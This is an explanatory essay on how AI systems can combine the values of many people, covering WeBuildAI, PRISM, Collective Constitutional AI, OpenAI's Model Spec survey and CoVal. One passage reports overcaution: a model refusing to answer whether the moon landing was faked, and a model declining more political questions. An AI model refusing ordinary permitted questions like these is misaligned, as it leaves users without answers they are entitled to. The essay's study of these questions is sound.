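Surveying a million more people would confirm the percentages, but the service would still need a rule for combining the answers, and choosing that rule is a value judgement. Majority votes between pairs of goals may not produce a winner. If three equal groups ranked the goals differently, two thirds of users could prefer viewing time to satisfaction, two thirds satisfaction to accuracy, and two thirds accuracy to viewing time. Averaging is also a rule, and a developer who trains one reward model on everyone's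 comparisons is combining their preferences, whether or not anyone has considered how.

### Stakeholders' models that vote

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and volunteers drove the food there. The nearest organisation often wasn't the neediest, so staff had to weigh travel time against need. In practice, 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations.

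The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since their last donation and several other factors. A program used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave each factor. Participants could then write their own scoring rule and compare it with the program's model on new questions. Of the 15 who made this comparison, ten chose the program's model and five chose their own rule.

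For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. If there are 100, the first gets 99 points, the second 98, and so on. The software adds up each recipient's points, a method called the Borda count, and shows the top twelve to a staff member, who makes the final choice.

All but one of the participants asked thought that influence should depend on people's roles. The researchers now had to decide how to weight people rather than objectives, and they did so by averaging the participants' proposals. The average gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%, and each staff member had about eight times as much influence as each donor.

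Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 past donations. Inequality between recipients was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 68 under the staff's actual choices. The areas receiving food had a median poverty rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.3% under the staff's choices, and the median distance was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

Wider input therefore changed the system's choices, at least in simulation, but participation may not explain all of the change. Picking recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly, with a score of 32, because the staff tended to pick organisations they remembered using recently. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participation mattered, since random choice would not have produced it. However, the researchers didn't test an algorithm built from the staff's models alone, which might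 have achieved much of the improvement.

The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member emphasised travel time when comparing pairs of recipients, but poverty and income when writing a rule. She eventually chose the model that emphasised travel time, because she thought travel time mattered more in practice.

### Whose ratings, and of what?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models. Some of the conversations were about the participants' values or about subjects that people around them disagree on. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participants rated every answer.

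The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with its overall position, one model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven places in Asia. Some of this may be noise, because even random samples of 100 people often produced different top-ranked models. In the American sample, people picked the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared beside up to three others, though that is far more often than chance would predict.

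Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. A panel of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative panel of the same size, but it left non-white people worse off. This is direct evidence that averaging can hide harm to a minority, because a company that checked only average ratings would have preferred the white panel. The study measured disagreement but did not train a model. It probably understates the disagreement because all the participants were online workers who spoke English.

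Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that developers may be unable to learn diverse values from such ratings. For example, a grieving person might want a reply that appeals to faith. If all four answers offered are secular, that person can only choose a secular one, and the data won't show that they wanted something else.

The researchers had 15,000 people in five countries choose between answers written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of them. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. Four standard methods of steering or training a model had limited success in teaching it these values from PRISM's answers, even though those answers came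 from 21 models.

Asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure from 15% to 60%, and all four methods then learned much better. Using more raters and more models had not achieved this. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect 233,319 comparisons, which they released for others to train on. Their experiments changed how models behaved, but each steered a model towards one chosen value, so they don't determine which value a model shared by everyone should favour.

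### A constitution drafted by the public

The AI company Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train on its choices. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults what the principles should be. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicate, nonsensical and irrelevant ones.

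The researchers then divided participants into two opinion groups based on how they had voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 95% of a group of 700 people and 40% of a group of 300 agree with a statement, overall support is 78.5%, but the score is 0.38, well below the cut-off of about 0.72. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included. Diverse approval in social media feeds follows the same idea.

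*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because neither group can impose a statement the other rejects. But it protects only minorities large and distinct enough to form their own group. If 5% of each group strongly oppose a statement everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.90.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models were equally good at language and mathematics tasks. Human raters found them about equally helpful but preferred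 Anthropic's version on harmlessness by a barely significant margin, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

This is the best evidence that wider input can change a language model's behaviour, because nothing else differed between the two models. Although the public model followed people's principles, its answers matched the views of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less well than the other model's, by two or three percentage points. This is probably because the principles about impartiality led it to decline more political questions.

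The participants voted on each principle separately and did not set any weights, and the researchers left the model to settle conflicts between principles. People who approve of both honesty and kindness, for example, haven't said which should take priority when the truth would hurt. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tested this for each principle separately. In a later evaluation by OpenAI, its models followed the company's own written rules between 72% and 89% of the time, which suggests that changing a rule doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour.

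### Who has the last word?

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) examined those rules, called the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with people about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's rankings, so the agreement may partly reflect that training rather than the rules.

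Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal review adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes that participants supported but OpenAI didn't adopt included allowing tailored political content and erotica for adults. The company had some good reasons for caution, since participants judged one conversation at a time and had little reason to think about mass political manipulation. Two months later, OpenAI announced its own decision to allow erotica for adults, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, reported a public backlash.

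The survey led to changes in the written rules, but OpenAI didn't report whether its models behaved differently as a result. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

In the same study, participants rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt and could add their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria, many of which conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another requires Islamic context. The researchers also made a short version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, which they say often reflects the dominant views among participants.

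In a test with new answers, the short list of criteria predicted people's preferences about as well as the full one. With either list, an individual preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more than 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. This doesn't show that shortening the list was harmless, because a small minority's views barely affect an average ranking. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score existing models and did not train any.

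Some participants wrote only "Yes" or "+1" as a criterion, and the researchers used language models to filter out such entries. The food-donation participants, who gave hours of their time, probably thought harder about their answers. But few people will volunteer for that, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. All but one of the food-donation participants were white, and none were clients of the food pantries, so pantry staff spoke for the clients.

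Governments can make the same substitution, consulting proxies instead of the people affected. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used software to score families' risk when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined the county's official account of whom it had consulted. The "external stakeholders" were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. No official document mentions the views that researchers gathered from affected families in 2019, even as something the county considered and rejected.

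### Separate models for separate groups

Developers can avoid averaging away a minority's judgements by giving different groups different models. PRISM links every rating to the profile of the person who gave it, so developers could train on one group's ratings or adapt a model to one person. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems assembled from models that different stakeholders contributed. The researchers still assembled and ran the systems themselves, but they suggest that the contributed models could vote on decisions, as in the food-donation study.

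A model for one group still averages the judgements of the people in it. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within each of their five countries, so a separate model for each country would still average away much of it. Requiring approval across groups avoids imposing one group's view, but it gives no guidance where the groups disagree.

Separate models also aren't enough when people have to share one decision. A chatbot can give a religious user and a secular user different replies, but 412 Food Rescue can send a load of bread to only one place, so its stakeholders still need a rule for combining their rankings.
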